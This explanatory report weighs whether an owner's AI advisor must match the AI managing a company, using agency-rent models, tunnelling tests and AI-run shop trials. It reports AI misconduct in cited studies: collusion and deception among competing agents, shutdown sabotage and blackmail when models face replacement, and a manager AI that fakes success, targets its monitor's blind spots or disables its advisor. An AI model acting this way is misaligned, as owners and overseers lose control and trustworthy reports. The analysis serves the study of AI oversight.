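# Must an owner's AI advisor be as capable as the AI that runs the company?

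## Owners, managing AI systems and AI advisors

In most large companies, the people who own the business do not run it. Shareholders provide the capital and have a claim on what remains after the company has paid staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Managers decide what to buy, whom to hire and what to charge. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means gave the best-known description of this separation of ownership from control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). The separation creates a difficulty because managers spend shareholders' money and know far more than shareholders do about where it goes.

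AI systems have begun to make some of the decisions that managers make, so far in very small businesses. If they come to run large ones, owners will face the old problem of overseeing an agent, but the agent may be faster and cleverer than any human manager. Owners could respond by getting AI systems of their own. In this report, the *owner* is a person or fund that holds shares in the company and is entitled to its residual value. The *managing AI* is the system, or group of systems, that makes the company's business decisions. The *advisor* is an AI system that works for the owner and checks what the managing AI does.

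An owner's AI advisor need not be as capable as the AI that runs the company. The company can pay for the best available model from its own funds, while an owner with a small stake may have to use a cheaper one. How much this difference matters depends on what owners want from monitoring.

### Why owners pay for monitoring

Economists treat the relation between owners and managers as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose conduct is hard to observe. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) calls Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) the classic paper on the problem. Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assuring the principal of its good conduct, and the loss that remains after both. An owner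 who wants to minimise the total stops adding monitoring when another dollar of it would save less than a dollar, even if some loss remains. An AI advisor can therefore be worth having even if it misses many problems, and catching every problem may cost too much.

Owners rely on auditors, boards, bonuses tied to profit and the threat of dismissal to keep human managers working in their interest. Kolt doubts that such incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well for AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale that people cannot follow. An owner can also guess what a human manager wants, usually money, standing or an easier life, but an AI system's goals are harder to know. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare setting those goals to writing a contract that cannot cover every case. Developers specify a reward, but the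 specification has gaps, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimising.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to force owners to hand over control. They think firms that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers, and that people may still draw income from capital while their part in economic decisions shrinks. They also think close human oversight of AI labour may fail because the work will be too fast, too extensive and too complex. Unlike human overseers, an AI advisor could at least keep up with the volume, but it might not understand what it was reading.

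### How far AI-run businesses have come

The AI-run businesses that outsiders have been able to inspect are small, and many lose money. In *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

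A second phase, which Anthropic described that December in *Project Vend* (2025), went better. With newer models and better tools, Claudius largely stopped having loss-making weeks, and the business spread to New York and London, though it still needed a lot of human help. Anthropic also put an AI "chief executive" over Claudius, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the business may have begun to make money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The chief executive was Claudius's manager rather than an owner's advisor, but this is still a case of one AI system failing to stop another from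 giving away the company's money.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a physical store, Andon Market in San Francisco. The company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent built on Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna's duties include hiring, stock, pricing and dealing with suppliers. The results have been poor. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter's account relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*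 (2026).

Accounts differ on how much of this Luna actually runs. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, the AI manager makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and takes the hard cases to "the Board". The SFGate reporter thought that humans still had to rubber-stamp everything, and a clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as though he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

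In September 2026, Andon Labs opened its software to others by launching Pion, which lets a customer set a general direction and leave the rest to AI agents with email, telephone, a browser and access to bank accounts. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian report on the launch, describes a lead agent that assigns tasks and sends the customer updates, so the customer need not deal with the other agents. This is convenient, but it means the owner hears about the company from the system that manages it. According to the same report, the projects on Pion are still losing money. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, another Andon Labs trial, AI systems invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. One of the entrants listed, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503.

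The losses are limited evidence because the models are getting better at running businesses. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French account of the launch, every model failed Andon's simulated vending business when the test appeared in late 2024, and Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline in May 2025. The account also reports that collusion and deceptive conduct appeared from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards in a version with several competing agents, and that Anthropic adjusted the training of a later model in response. For owners, a manager that can collude with its competitors is a more serious problem than one that gives away stock.

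There is much less public evidence on the advisor's side. The closest trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in an office marketplace, with no human intervention once trading began. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of the price.

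The users did not notice the difference between the two models, rating the fairness of their deals 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results under Opus and 11 under Haiku. These were volunteers trading household goods with colleagues, and haggling differs from spotting misconduct. Still, owners probably cannot use their own satisfaction to tell whether their advisor is outclassed.

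### A worked example

A hypothetical company is worth $1 billion and each year buys inputs that would cost $200 million at market prices. Its managing AI sends the orders to a favoured supplier that charges 3% above market. The owners lose $6 million a year, or 0.6% of the company's value. A fund with 1% of the shares loses $60,000 of that.

This is *value extraction*, a transfer of the company's value away from its owners without their informed consent. If the managing AI is favouring an ally, the extraction is self-dealing, which is one of several forms it can take. But extraction need not involve anything like greed. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents that make purchases could also be systematically biased towards certain marketplaces, or open to manipulation by a third party, and the owners would still lose $6 million in either case. Mere blunders are not value extraction. Willison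 (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, repeats a story about an AI manager that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. If the café paid the market price, the money was wasted, but the supplier got no more than the eggs were worth.

To be of use against the overcharge, an advisor has to support three steps.

1. **Detecting it.** The advisor must work out what the inputs ought to cost. A supplier that charges 3% more may deliver faster or send fewer faulty parts, so the invoice alone does not settle the matter. An advisor's *detection rate* is the share of real cases of extraction that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of honest transactions that it flags. Any advisor can reach a perfect detection rate by objecting to everything.
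2. **Proving it.** A suspicion has to become evidence that persuades someone else, such as a director, a judge or the other shareholders. These people may understand less than the advisor does, and the managing AI can offer them its own explanation of the price.
3. **Getting it stopped or repaid.** Someone with authority has to cancel the contract, replace the managing AI or recover the money. The advisor can recommend this and prepare the papers, but the power has to belong to the owners or to a body that acts for them.

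If any of these steps fails, the owners are no better off. Suppose, for illustration, that the advisor has an 80% chance of detecting the overcharge, that it can prove half of what it detects, and that the owners manage to stop half of what it proves. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, so the advisor saves an average of $1.2 million of the annual $6 million. With perfect detection and the same odds at the later steps, it would save $1.5 million. With the original 80% detection rate, but owners who could act on everything the advisor proved, it would save $2.4 million. These figures leave out deterrence, since a managing AI that expected to be caught might not favour the supplier at all. Greater capability helps most with detection, somewhat with proof, and very little when owners lack the power to act.

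### What "as capable" can mean

People who say that an advisor should be as capable as the manager may have any of four things in mind.

One possible requirement is that both systems run on the same generation of model. This is the easiest to check but perhaps the least informative, since models in the same generation can be very unequal. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 share a version number, yet Haiku's users got worse prices than Opus's users. The models would have to match in size as well as generation for the comparison to mean much.

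Another is equal *inference compute*, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. Two copies of one model are not evenly matched if one spends a day drafting a supply contract and the other spends a few seconds reading it. Similarly, one of the most effective changes in the second phase of *Project Vend* was requiring Claudius, the shopkeeper, to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. This extra work made the quotes more realistic.

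Capability also includes skill in the domain, which for an advisor mostly means accounting, pricing and law. General ability does not guarantee this skill. When an Anthropic engineer proposed that Claudius agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, neither Claudius nor its chief executive saw a problem. Another employee had to tell them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Knowing this obscure law made the employee a better advisor on that question than either AI system.

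The last consideration is whether the advisor and the managing AI have equal information. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Claudius, the AI running the shop, could not always see what it had paid for its stock. To make sales at a loss less likely, Anthropic changed the inventory system to show these costs, which gave Claudius better information but did not make it more capable.

It is better to separate an advisor's capability (its model generation, inference compute and domain skill) from its access to information, because owners get them in different ways. They can buy capability from an AI developer, but they depend on the cooperation of the company, which is the party under suspicion, for invoices, rival quotes and the managing AI's records, unless the law or the company's own rules oblige it to hand them over. In the invented company, an advisor that matched the managing AI in every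 skill could not establish the overcharge without seeing the invoices. A clerk with the invoices and a spreadsheet could establish it if the inputs were standard goods with a published price.

*Parity* will therefore mean equal capability at the task in question, and the *capability gap* is how far the managing AI exceeds the advisor at that task. The gap between the same two systems can vary by task. An advisor might nearly match the managing AI at comparing prices but be far behind at understanding why a contract is structured as it is.

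The owner of the invented company needs to know how much less capable than the managing AI her advisor can be and still protect her, given the records the advisor can see and the powers she can use.

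## Whether a smarter manager takes more from its owners

The gap in capability between an owner's AI advisor and the AI that manages her company matters to her only if a smarter manager would take more from her than a less capable one. Many people who write about AI assume that it would. The economist Robin Hanson does not, and his dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano shows what the assumption depends on.

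### Hanson's case for modest losses

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control of an economy run by AI systems. In one, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as reported profit, and these goals gradually diverge from what people want. In the other, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Both involve investors. In passages that Hanson quotes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Christiano imagines investors surrounded by advisors who trick them into thinking they have had an impact, and an automated corporation that runs off with the money.

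Hanson reads this as a forecast about agents and principals. An *agency rent* is what an agent earns beyond the pay needed to hire it, because the principal cannot see all that it knows and does. Agency failure is the broader problem of the principal getting less of what she wants, whether or not the agent gains. Hanson finds it plausible that both grow roughly in line with the value of the work. A manager that doubled the value of the $1 billion company might also double the annual overcharge, from $6 million to $12 million, and the owners would still be far better off. Hanson argues that for Christiano to be right, the losses would have to outgrow the gains by so much that more capable agents left people worse off.

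Hanson knows of no support in economics for the idea that a smarter manager takes more from its owners. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are an unreliable measure of effort, when agents are hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. Intelligence is not among the factors he lists. Economists usually assume that the agent is perfectly rational, which amounts to being infinitely smart, and their models still tend to produce modest rents.

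Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child would do worse on average by hiring more capable agents, and suspects the child would do better. He therefore thinks those who believe AI is different need to argue for it.

This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence by itself ruins the principal. But Hanson compares agents that differ only in intelligence, and several items on his list could change along with capability. A managing AI may make thousands of decisions an hour, too many for its owners to see most of them. Copies of one model running many companies might also coordinate more easily than human executives do.

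### Kings, courts and missing models

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, replied with two examples from history. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson had looked at economic relations, where courts and rivals usually prevent such betrayal, and economists' models assume that someone will enforce the contract. If no institution could punish a powerful AI, Armstrong argued, most of that literature would be irrelevant.

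Examples of deposed kings are poor evidence about averages. One commenter noted that we would need to compare how often child rulers fell with how often adult rulers did. Hanson similarly answered that a few betrayals hardly show that agency problems are larger when agents are smarter. Armstrong's point about enforcement still holds, but it is less pressing for a shareholder than for a king, because company law and the courts already offer her some protection from her manager. She is in Edward's position only if the managing AI becomes so powerful that a court cannot enforce its orders against it.

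Christiano's reply, in the comments on Hanson's post, is more relevant to advisors. He said that economists assume the principal is infinitely smart too, so their models do not cover cases where only the agent is. He thought specialists would treat greater intelligence like extra information. On that view, an owner who cannot work out from the invoices that a price is too high is no better off than one who never received them.

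Christiano also changed the example of the child monarch. In his version, the child suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisors, because competition between the kingdoms forces the child to defer more and more to its own advisors.

Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause agency failures, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of it. He added that some economists had modelled perfectly rational agents working for less rational principals without finding huge extra rents, and that critics who disagreed should produce a model.

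Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched extensively for such models and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal is more boundedly rational than the agent, meaning more limited in its ability to reason. Economists have usually had reason to study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits the mistakes of the people it deals with. Two papers are too few to support or refute Hanson's reassurance. Carlier and Davidson also warned that the results of agency models depend heavily on their assumptions, so nobody should expect a general answer about the size of AI rents. Hanson objected that critics could say this about any theory, and that he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with the other side.

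For their review, Carlier and Davidson had also asked Christiano whether his scenario needs unusually high rents, and he did not think so. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and accumulate them. The serious losses would come later, when the systems used their wealth and influence against human interests. Economists can use agency models to estimate how much a manager takes, but not what it does with the money.

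The two men disagreed less than Hanson had supposed, but they left open whether a more capable manager takes a bigger rent. Early experiments did not settle the question. A comment under Hanson's post cites one by Phelps and Ranson (2023), who gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the interests of agent and principal conflicted. Agents built on both models overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly to what the principal could see, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Exploitation does not appear simply to rise with capability here, but both models are now very old and neither was managing a company.

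### Deriving the rent

*Illustration of moral hazard* (2025), a set of university slides, presents the standard model of hidden effort, with two levels of effort and two possible outcomes. The manager either works for the owner or does not. The owner cannot see which, but she sees a signal, such as a profit report, that is either good or bad. The signal is good with probability *p1* if the manager works and with a lower probability, *p0*, if it does not. Working costs the manager *c*.

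An AI need not find work tiring. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that developers could design agents that never shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary. But a tireless manager may still have the wrong goals, so *c* is best understood as whatever the manager gives up by serving the owners, such as a benefit it could have sent to an ally.

Suppose that the owner pays a bonus *b* after a good signal and nothing after a bad one, and that she cannot fine the manager. If it works, it expects *p1·b − c*. If it does not, it expects *p0·b*. It will work only if

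*p1·b − c ≥ p0·b*, which means *b ≥ c/(p1 − p0)*.

The owner offers the smallest bonus that meets this condition. The manager then expects to receive *p1·c/(p1 − p0)*, and its rent is what remains after the cost of working:

*rent = p1·c/(p1 − p0) − c = p0·c/(p1 − p0)*.

The table shows the result when working costs $1 million and an honest manager gets a good signal 80% of the time.

| Chance of a good signal without working (*p0*) | Bonus needed | Expected pay | Rent |
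|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $2.5 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| 0.5 | $3.3 million | $2.7 million | $1.7 million |
| 0.6 | $5 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| 0.7 | $10 million | $8 million | $7 million |

A manager that raises *p0* from 0.4 to 0.7 by learning to fake success gets seven times the rent for the same work. The owner has to pay this much because the signal has become a poor guide to what the manager did.

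Skill at the real job has the opposite effect. If a more capable manager gets a good signal 95% of the time when it works, and is no better at faking one, its rent falls from $1 million to about $0.7 million. If it improves at both, so that *p1* is 0.95 and *p0* is 0.7, the rent rises to $2.8 million. The effect therefore depends on how much of the extra skill goes into doing the job and how much into faking good signals. Hanson can be right that smarter agents are not worse as such, and Christiano can also be right to worry about systems that excel at whatever people measure.

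The rent also depends on the manager's inability to pay a fine. *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that hidden effort alone causes no inefficiency if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average pay. In the first row of the table, the owner could pay $1.5 million after a good signal and collect a $1 million fine after a bad one. The manager would still choose to work, its average pay would be $1 million, and the rent would be zero. In the last row, the fine would have to be $7 million. The fine needed to eliminate the rent always equals the rent, so a manager with no money of its own keeps the rent.

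For the same reason, competition might limit rents less than one would hope. Carlier and Davidson thought it could hold them down because AI systems are easy to copy, but in this model, a rival that offered to manage the company for a smaller bonus would have no reason to work once it had the job. To compete, its developer would have to pay the owners for the position in advance.

An owner may also decide that the bonus is not worth paying. Ray (2012) calls this choice "efficiency versus rent" in his lecture notes, *Microeconomics 2*. Suppose that the manager's work adds $5 million to the company's value. When *p0* is 0.4, the owner pays $2 million on average and keeps $3 million. When it is 0.7, she would have to pay $8 million, so she offers no bonus and the manager does not work. The manager then earns no rent, but the owner has lost the $3 million. Rents can therefore be small even when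 owners lose a lot, so owners can take less comfort from Hanson's survey of the literature.

### What a weak advisor does to the rent

An advisor can help by making it harder for the manager to succeed without working. Suppose that *p0* is 0.7 and the advisor exposes one in seven of the good signals that the manager gets without working. That lowers *p0* to 0.6 and cuts the rent by $4 million, from $7 million to $3 million. Exposing two in seven would lower *p0* to 0.5 and the rent to about $1.7 million, saving only another $1.3 million. A mediocre advisor can therefore deliver most of the savings that a much better one would.

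The advisor does have to tell good work from bad, because rejecting good signals at random doesn't lower the rent, however many it rejects. If it rejected two in seven of all good signals, including the honest ones, *p1* would fall to 0.57, *p0* would fall in the same proportion, and the rent would still be $7 million.

These figures assume that the owner knows how easily the manager can fake success. Suppose she believes *p0* is 0.4 when it is really 0.7, and offers a bonus of $2.5 million. The manager would clear $1 million by working and $1.75 million by faking, so it fakes, and she pays an average of $1.75 million for nothing. Carlier and Davidson describe a model of this kind, in which an employer does not realise that a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of the future. Economists told them that little can be learned from such models because the conclusion follows almost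 directly from assuming the employer is ignorant. Hanson replied that supply and demand is also simple but still useful.

An advisor can help an owner even if it never catches the manager cheating. If it can work out that the reported figures are easy to manipulate, the owner can stop tying the manager's bonus to them. Working that out probably takes less skill than proving that the manager manipulated the figures last quarter.

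### How often owners must catch the manager

A penalty can do some of the work of a capable advisor. Suppose that the managing AI gains *g* by favouring a supplier. With probability *d* the owners catch it, and then it has to return the gain and also lose *F*. It expects to make *(1 − d)·g − d·F*, which is zero or less when

*d ≥ g/(g + F)*.

A penalty of $54 million deters the manager from the $6 million overcharge if the owners catch it 10% of the time. With a penalty of $6 million, they would have to catch it 50% of the time. If the manager only had to give the money back, the owners would have to catch it every time, because otherwise the manager could gain from overcharging and would risk nothing.

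Catching the manager here means detecting the overcharge, proving it and getting the money back. In the earlier example, the advisor detected 80% of overcharges but the owners stopped only a quarter of those, so the manager had a 20% chance of being caught. That chance deters the manager if the penalty is at least $24 million. If the penalty is below $18 million, even a perfect advisor would not be enough, because the owners would still stop only a quarter of the overcharges it detected. They would then do better to spend on stronger legal rights than on a more capable model.

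If the supplier keeps the $6 million even after the owners expose the scheme, the manager's expected gain becomes *g − d·F*, and the penalty deters the manager only if *d* is at least *g/F*. A $6 million penalty would then work only if the owners caught the manager every time.

The capability gap creates a further problem, because a more capable manager may be able to choose the schemes its owners' advisor is worst at catching. Suppose an advisor catches 80% of inflated prices and 5% of contracts with costs buried in the small print. If the two schemes were equally common, it would catch 42.5% of cases overall. But a managing AI that understood the advisor's weaknesses would use only the small print, and the penalty would have to reach $114 million to deter it, even if the owners acted on every case the advisor caught. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of cases can therefore overstate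 how well an advisor would do against a cleverer opponent.

### What an AI manager can lose

A human executive who steals can lose their job, reputation, savings and freedom. It is much less clear what *F* would be for an AI.

Replacement is the obvious penalty, but it works only if it would prevent something the managing AI is trying to achieve. The AI might be indifferent to being replaced. Or its only goal might be to benefit an ally, and it might expect another copy of the same model to continue doing so. And if the company already plans to move to a newer model in three months, dismissal shortens the current model's time in the job by only three months. In each case, *F* may be much smaller than owners who rely on the threat of dismissal think.

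A managing AI that does care about replacement may be worse. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses simulations in which models learned that they were about to be replaced. Misconduct was consistent across frontier models, the most capable of their time, and disappeared only when the model faced neither a threat nor a conflict between its goals and its instructions. Hadfield and Koh likewise mention tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it thought were trying to shut it down. These settings were artificial, but they illustrate a possibility that the deterrence condition leaves out. The condition assumes that a bigger penalty makes the manager behave, when it could also give the manager more reason to disable the advisor.

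Retraining raises the same difficulty, since a system that wants to keep its present goals has a reason to resist any change to them. But it has one advantage over dismissal, which is that if one owner discovers a fault and the developer corrects it in the underlying model, every other company using that model could be protected too. This repairs a fault after it is found, and it deters the managing AI only if the AI foresees the correction and wants to avoid it.

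The law could instead make a person or firm pay. Hadfield and Koh consider a rule under which every AI agent that makes contracts must be registered to a human or legal entity responsible for all the agent's actions. They point out that courts seldom hold people liable for conduct they could neither foresee nor control, and even strict product liability has exceptions. The ordinary law of agency also limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, which is very hard to define when the instruction is something like "go and make a million dollars."

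If the company itself is the legally responsible operator, its shareholders pay the fine for an AI that has already robbed them. The liability therefore has to fall on somebody else, such as the developer or an outside firm that runs the system. The threat of a $54 million judgment could then make misconduct less likely by leading the developer to test and train its model more carefully, but it would not give a badly trained model any reason to hold back.

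Hadfield and Koh also discuss treating AI agents somewhat like corporations, which can be sued in their own name. The agents would need assets that a court could seize. In the standard model, the rent arises because there is nothing to collect from the manager. Seizable assets would address this, but only up to their value. A managing AI with $6 million in its account cannot lose $54 million. Losing the account would also punish the AI only if it valued the money for its own purposes.

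Companies could add to the penalty by refusing to hire AI systems with a record of bad conduct. Hadfield and Koh cite research showing that records of past conduct can sustain cooperation, but warn that AI agents might erase or falsify them. They also ask whether a system that broke one contract by accident should be permanently blacklisted. A blacklist would need a reliable way to identify AI agents, which does not yet exist. Without one, a developer could presumably offer much the same model under a new name.

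None of these penalties deters extraction that the managing AI does not deliberately choose. If it favours a marketplace because of a bias in its training, or because an outsider has manipulated it, it never weighs the gain against the risk of a penalty. The owners then depend on the advisor to find the loss and on their own powers to stop it, whatever the size of *F*.

### Cheap advisors against corporate AI

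The models so far have one owner and one manager, who both follow set rules. Jan Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, has a broader reason to doubt that personal AI systems will protect people. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, he imagines that everyone has an AI representative that serves them faithfully. He argues that companies and governments will also have such systems and can spend far more on computing power. He expects a cheap personal model to lose to a company's best model running at full capacity.

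A large company can already hire better lawyers than most of its opponents. But both sides still rely on human thinking, and a company's thinking is often limited by what its best employee can do, so an individual can sometimes outwit it. Kulveit thinks this protection will disappear because companies will benefit more than individuals from moving their thinking to AI. Companies now lose a lot of information and time passing decisions between people, whereas their AI systems could share everything.

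Even if the law gave companies and individuals equally capable models, Kulveit expects companies to coordinate better, because their systems would work towards one goal while individuals' representatives would have many. He thinks representatives would help slightly, but concludes that people need institutions like a state, designed to keep power in their hands.

Kulveit admits that the effect of unequal ability on bargaining is unclear. His group began experiments in which AI systems negotiated with one another, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money. His argument also fits a lawsuit or a negotiation better than it fits monitoring. A slightly worse lawyer can lose everything, but an advisor that exposes only one undeserved success in seven still saves the owner $4 million in the example above.

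Shareholders also have more in common than citizens do, because nearly all of them want the company to be worth more. They may still fail to act together, mostly because each would rather let the others pay. One commenter on Kulveit's post thought that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. Another asked why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders.

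Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks shareholders could lose control even if they keep their shares. He compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held most of the capital and ran the government, yet became a minor or irrelevant force within one or two centuries. New wealth came from factories and railways, in which the old owners often had no stake. They also could not charge an industrialist the full value of a site, because he knew what a factory there would earn and they did not. Millidge expects wealth to leak to AI systems in a similar way. If existing owners miss even 1% of the value in each round of growth, their share of the economy shrinks geometrically and halves after 69 rounds.

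Much of this decline in owners' importance happens without managers taking anything from them. If an owner's fortune grows fivefold while the economy grows fiftyfold, she becomes less important, but nobody has cheated her. Millidge thinks people might live extremely well during such a decline. An advisor can do little about it beyond suggesting better investments.

His last reason is more relevant. Investors already know little about the inside of the companies they own, have less at stake in each one than its managers do, and use their control mainly to prevent the worst abuses. He expects these problems to become much more acute when the managers are AI systems that think faster and process more information. If so, ordinary rents alone could shift wealth substantially. If a managing AI and its allies took 0.6% of the owners' wealth every year, as the supplier does in the worked example,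 no single year's loss would look alarming. But after 30 years the owners would have about 17% less than they otherwise would, assuming nothing else changed.

### Warnings and an AI police

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* have replied that owners would anticipate this. One critic argues that shareholders and directors want to keep their power, so they will ask AI advisors how a proposed change in the company's structure would affect that power. If faithful advisors tell them the change would leave them powerless, the shareholders and directors will vote against it. If some companies took their owners' money anyway, the rest of the world could pursue them through the courts.

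An opponent answered that companies that stop to consult people will lose to companies that do not. This is a serious objection to requiring human approval of every purchase, but a weaker one to the critic's proposal, which was only that owners ask for advice at some point. A shareholder can let the managing AI buy inputs at any speed and still have an advisor examine the year's contracts before the annual meeting. Kulveit replied that the critic overestimates how much control individuals have even now, since chief executives and prime ministers partly serve the institutions they are supposed to lead. The critic's argument also depends on advisors being both loyal and capable enough to recognise the danger, because a loyal advisor that does not understand a proposal will not warn the owner about it.

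Another critic expects society to create a kind of AI police that keeps blatant lying rare, much as the law does for companies now. He thinks AI systems will probably be honest enough for this to work, though he sees perhaps a 20% chance that they secretly scheme and a 10% chance that they lie or tamper with measurements for other reasons. He adds that pessimists have to explain why people happily buy shares in companies they barely understand, and why those companies mostly serve their shareholders.

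A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that policing outright lies is probably feasible, but thought that much of the harm from unethical business comes from ruthless optimisation and from misleading people without saying anything false. The overcharge in the worked example is this kind of harm, since the supplier's invoices could all be genuine and the managing AI could truthfully report that it had paid the contract price. An AI police that looked only for false statements would therefore miss the overcharge.

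## What self-dealing looks like and what the advisor can see

Some kinds of extraction are much easier to find than an overcharge on genuine invoices, and others are harder. The skill an advisor needs depends on which kind it is looking for and on which records it can open.

### Matching, comparing and judging

Some extraction contradicts a record. Suppose the favoured supplier in the worked example secretly belongs to the operator, the firm that runs the managing AI for the company. The advisor can discover this by checking suppliers against a register of company owners. Clerks already do such work, and a cheap model could do it for every supplier every night. The check would fail if the advisor had no access to the register, or if the operator had hidden its ownership behind a company in a country that publishes no such register.

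If the supplier has no hidden connection, the advisor has to show that the price is too high, and one invoice is rarely enough. Suppose honest prices for the input typically vary by about 10% between orders. A single order at 3% above the market average then looks normal. But the typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. Over 100 orders it is about 1%, so a steady 3% overcharge stands out. A modest advisor can therefore detect the overcharge from 100 invoices, when even a brilliant one could not detect it from a single invoice. More invoices will not rule out an honest premium for faster delivery, which would also appear on every order, so the advisor needs the delivery records to check for that.

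Self-dealing is hardest to detect when no record contradicts the managing AI's account and there is no comparable price. Suppose the managing AI buys a smaller rival for $50 million, and the advisor thinks a loyal manager would have paid $40 million or walked away. The company may make only one such purchase, so the advisor can't look for a pattern across many. It has to work out what a loyal manager would have done with the same information, which is nearly the same as doing the manager's job. The advisor faces the same problem if the managing AI persuades the board to judge it on sales growth shortly before it cuts prices, or if it uses computing power for questionable purposes. Usage records might show that it spent 10,000 processor hours on a "market simulation", but only someone who understands the simulation can tell whether the company needed it. The most extreme cases are financial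 products whose flaws no feasible computation can find.

The full results of *Make Me a Million-Bench* show how little an advisor can tell from profit figures alone. Andon Labs had three frontier models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money in that time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average result, a loss of $89 per business, with no sales and only $65 per business spent on advertising. A loyal manager with five doubtful ideas might have left most of the money unspent, but so might a manager that did not care, and the profit figure would be the same.

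A managing AI can also turn a scheme that the advisor could check by comparing prices into one that requires judgement. If it buys the inputs, their maintenance and some software from its ally under a single contract, no published price applies to the bundle. The advisor then has to judge whether the price is fair, and the capability gap matters most for judgements of this kind.

### Who gains

The advisor will also search better if it knows who might be benefiting. An AI system with aims of its own might have more use for computing power, passwords or copies of itself than for money, so the advisor would look at server bills and access permissions as well as payments.

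The developer or operator could gain without anyone planning it. Developers commonly charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. A managing AI that reasoned for twice as long as it needed to would cost the company more and earn its developer more. It might also favor its developer's other products. To detect this, the advisor would compare the company's AI spending with that of similar companies.

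A controlling shareholder, who has enough votes to choose the board, could tell the managing AI what to do. The AI might then obey every instruction while the other shareholders lost money. Economists know more about this case than the other two because controlling families have long run companies at other shareholders' expense.

### Finding tunnelling from outside

Economists call self-dealing *tunnelling*, a word Czechs coined for removing a company's assets as if through an underground tunnel. *Tunneling*, a short 2000 paper by Simon Johnson and three colleagues, brought the word into general use and argued that much tunnelling is legal even in rich countries. In one of the paper's French cases, the family that controlled a company set up a second company of its own, which built a warehouse and leased it to the first. A minority shareholder sued and lost. The shareholder knew about the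 lease, so detection was not the difficulty. The court accepted that the company had a use for the warehouse.

Most tunnellers are less open. Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, devised a test that outsiders can run on published accounts. They studied Indian business groups, in which one family controls several listed companies but is entitled to very different shares of their profits. If a family gets 10% of the profits of one company and 60% of another's, moving $100 from the first to the second raises the family's share from $10 to $60. The other shareholders in the first company pay for it. The test follows money that a company ought to have earned:

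1. Predict each company's profit from its industry. The economists took the average return on assets of the other companies in the industry and multiplied it by the company's own assets. When an industry has a good year, the prediction rises for reasons that no single company controls.
2. Compare group companies with independent ones. When predicted profit rose by one rupee, an independent company's reported profit rose by 1.05 rupees. A group company's rose by about 0.30 rupees less.
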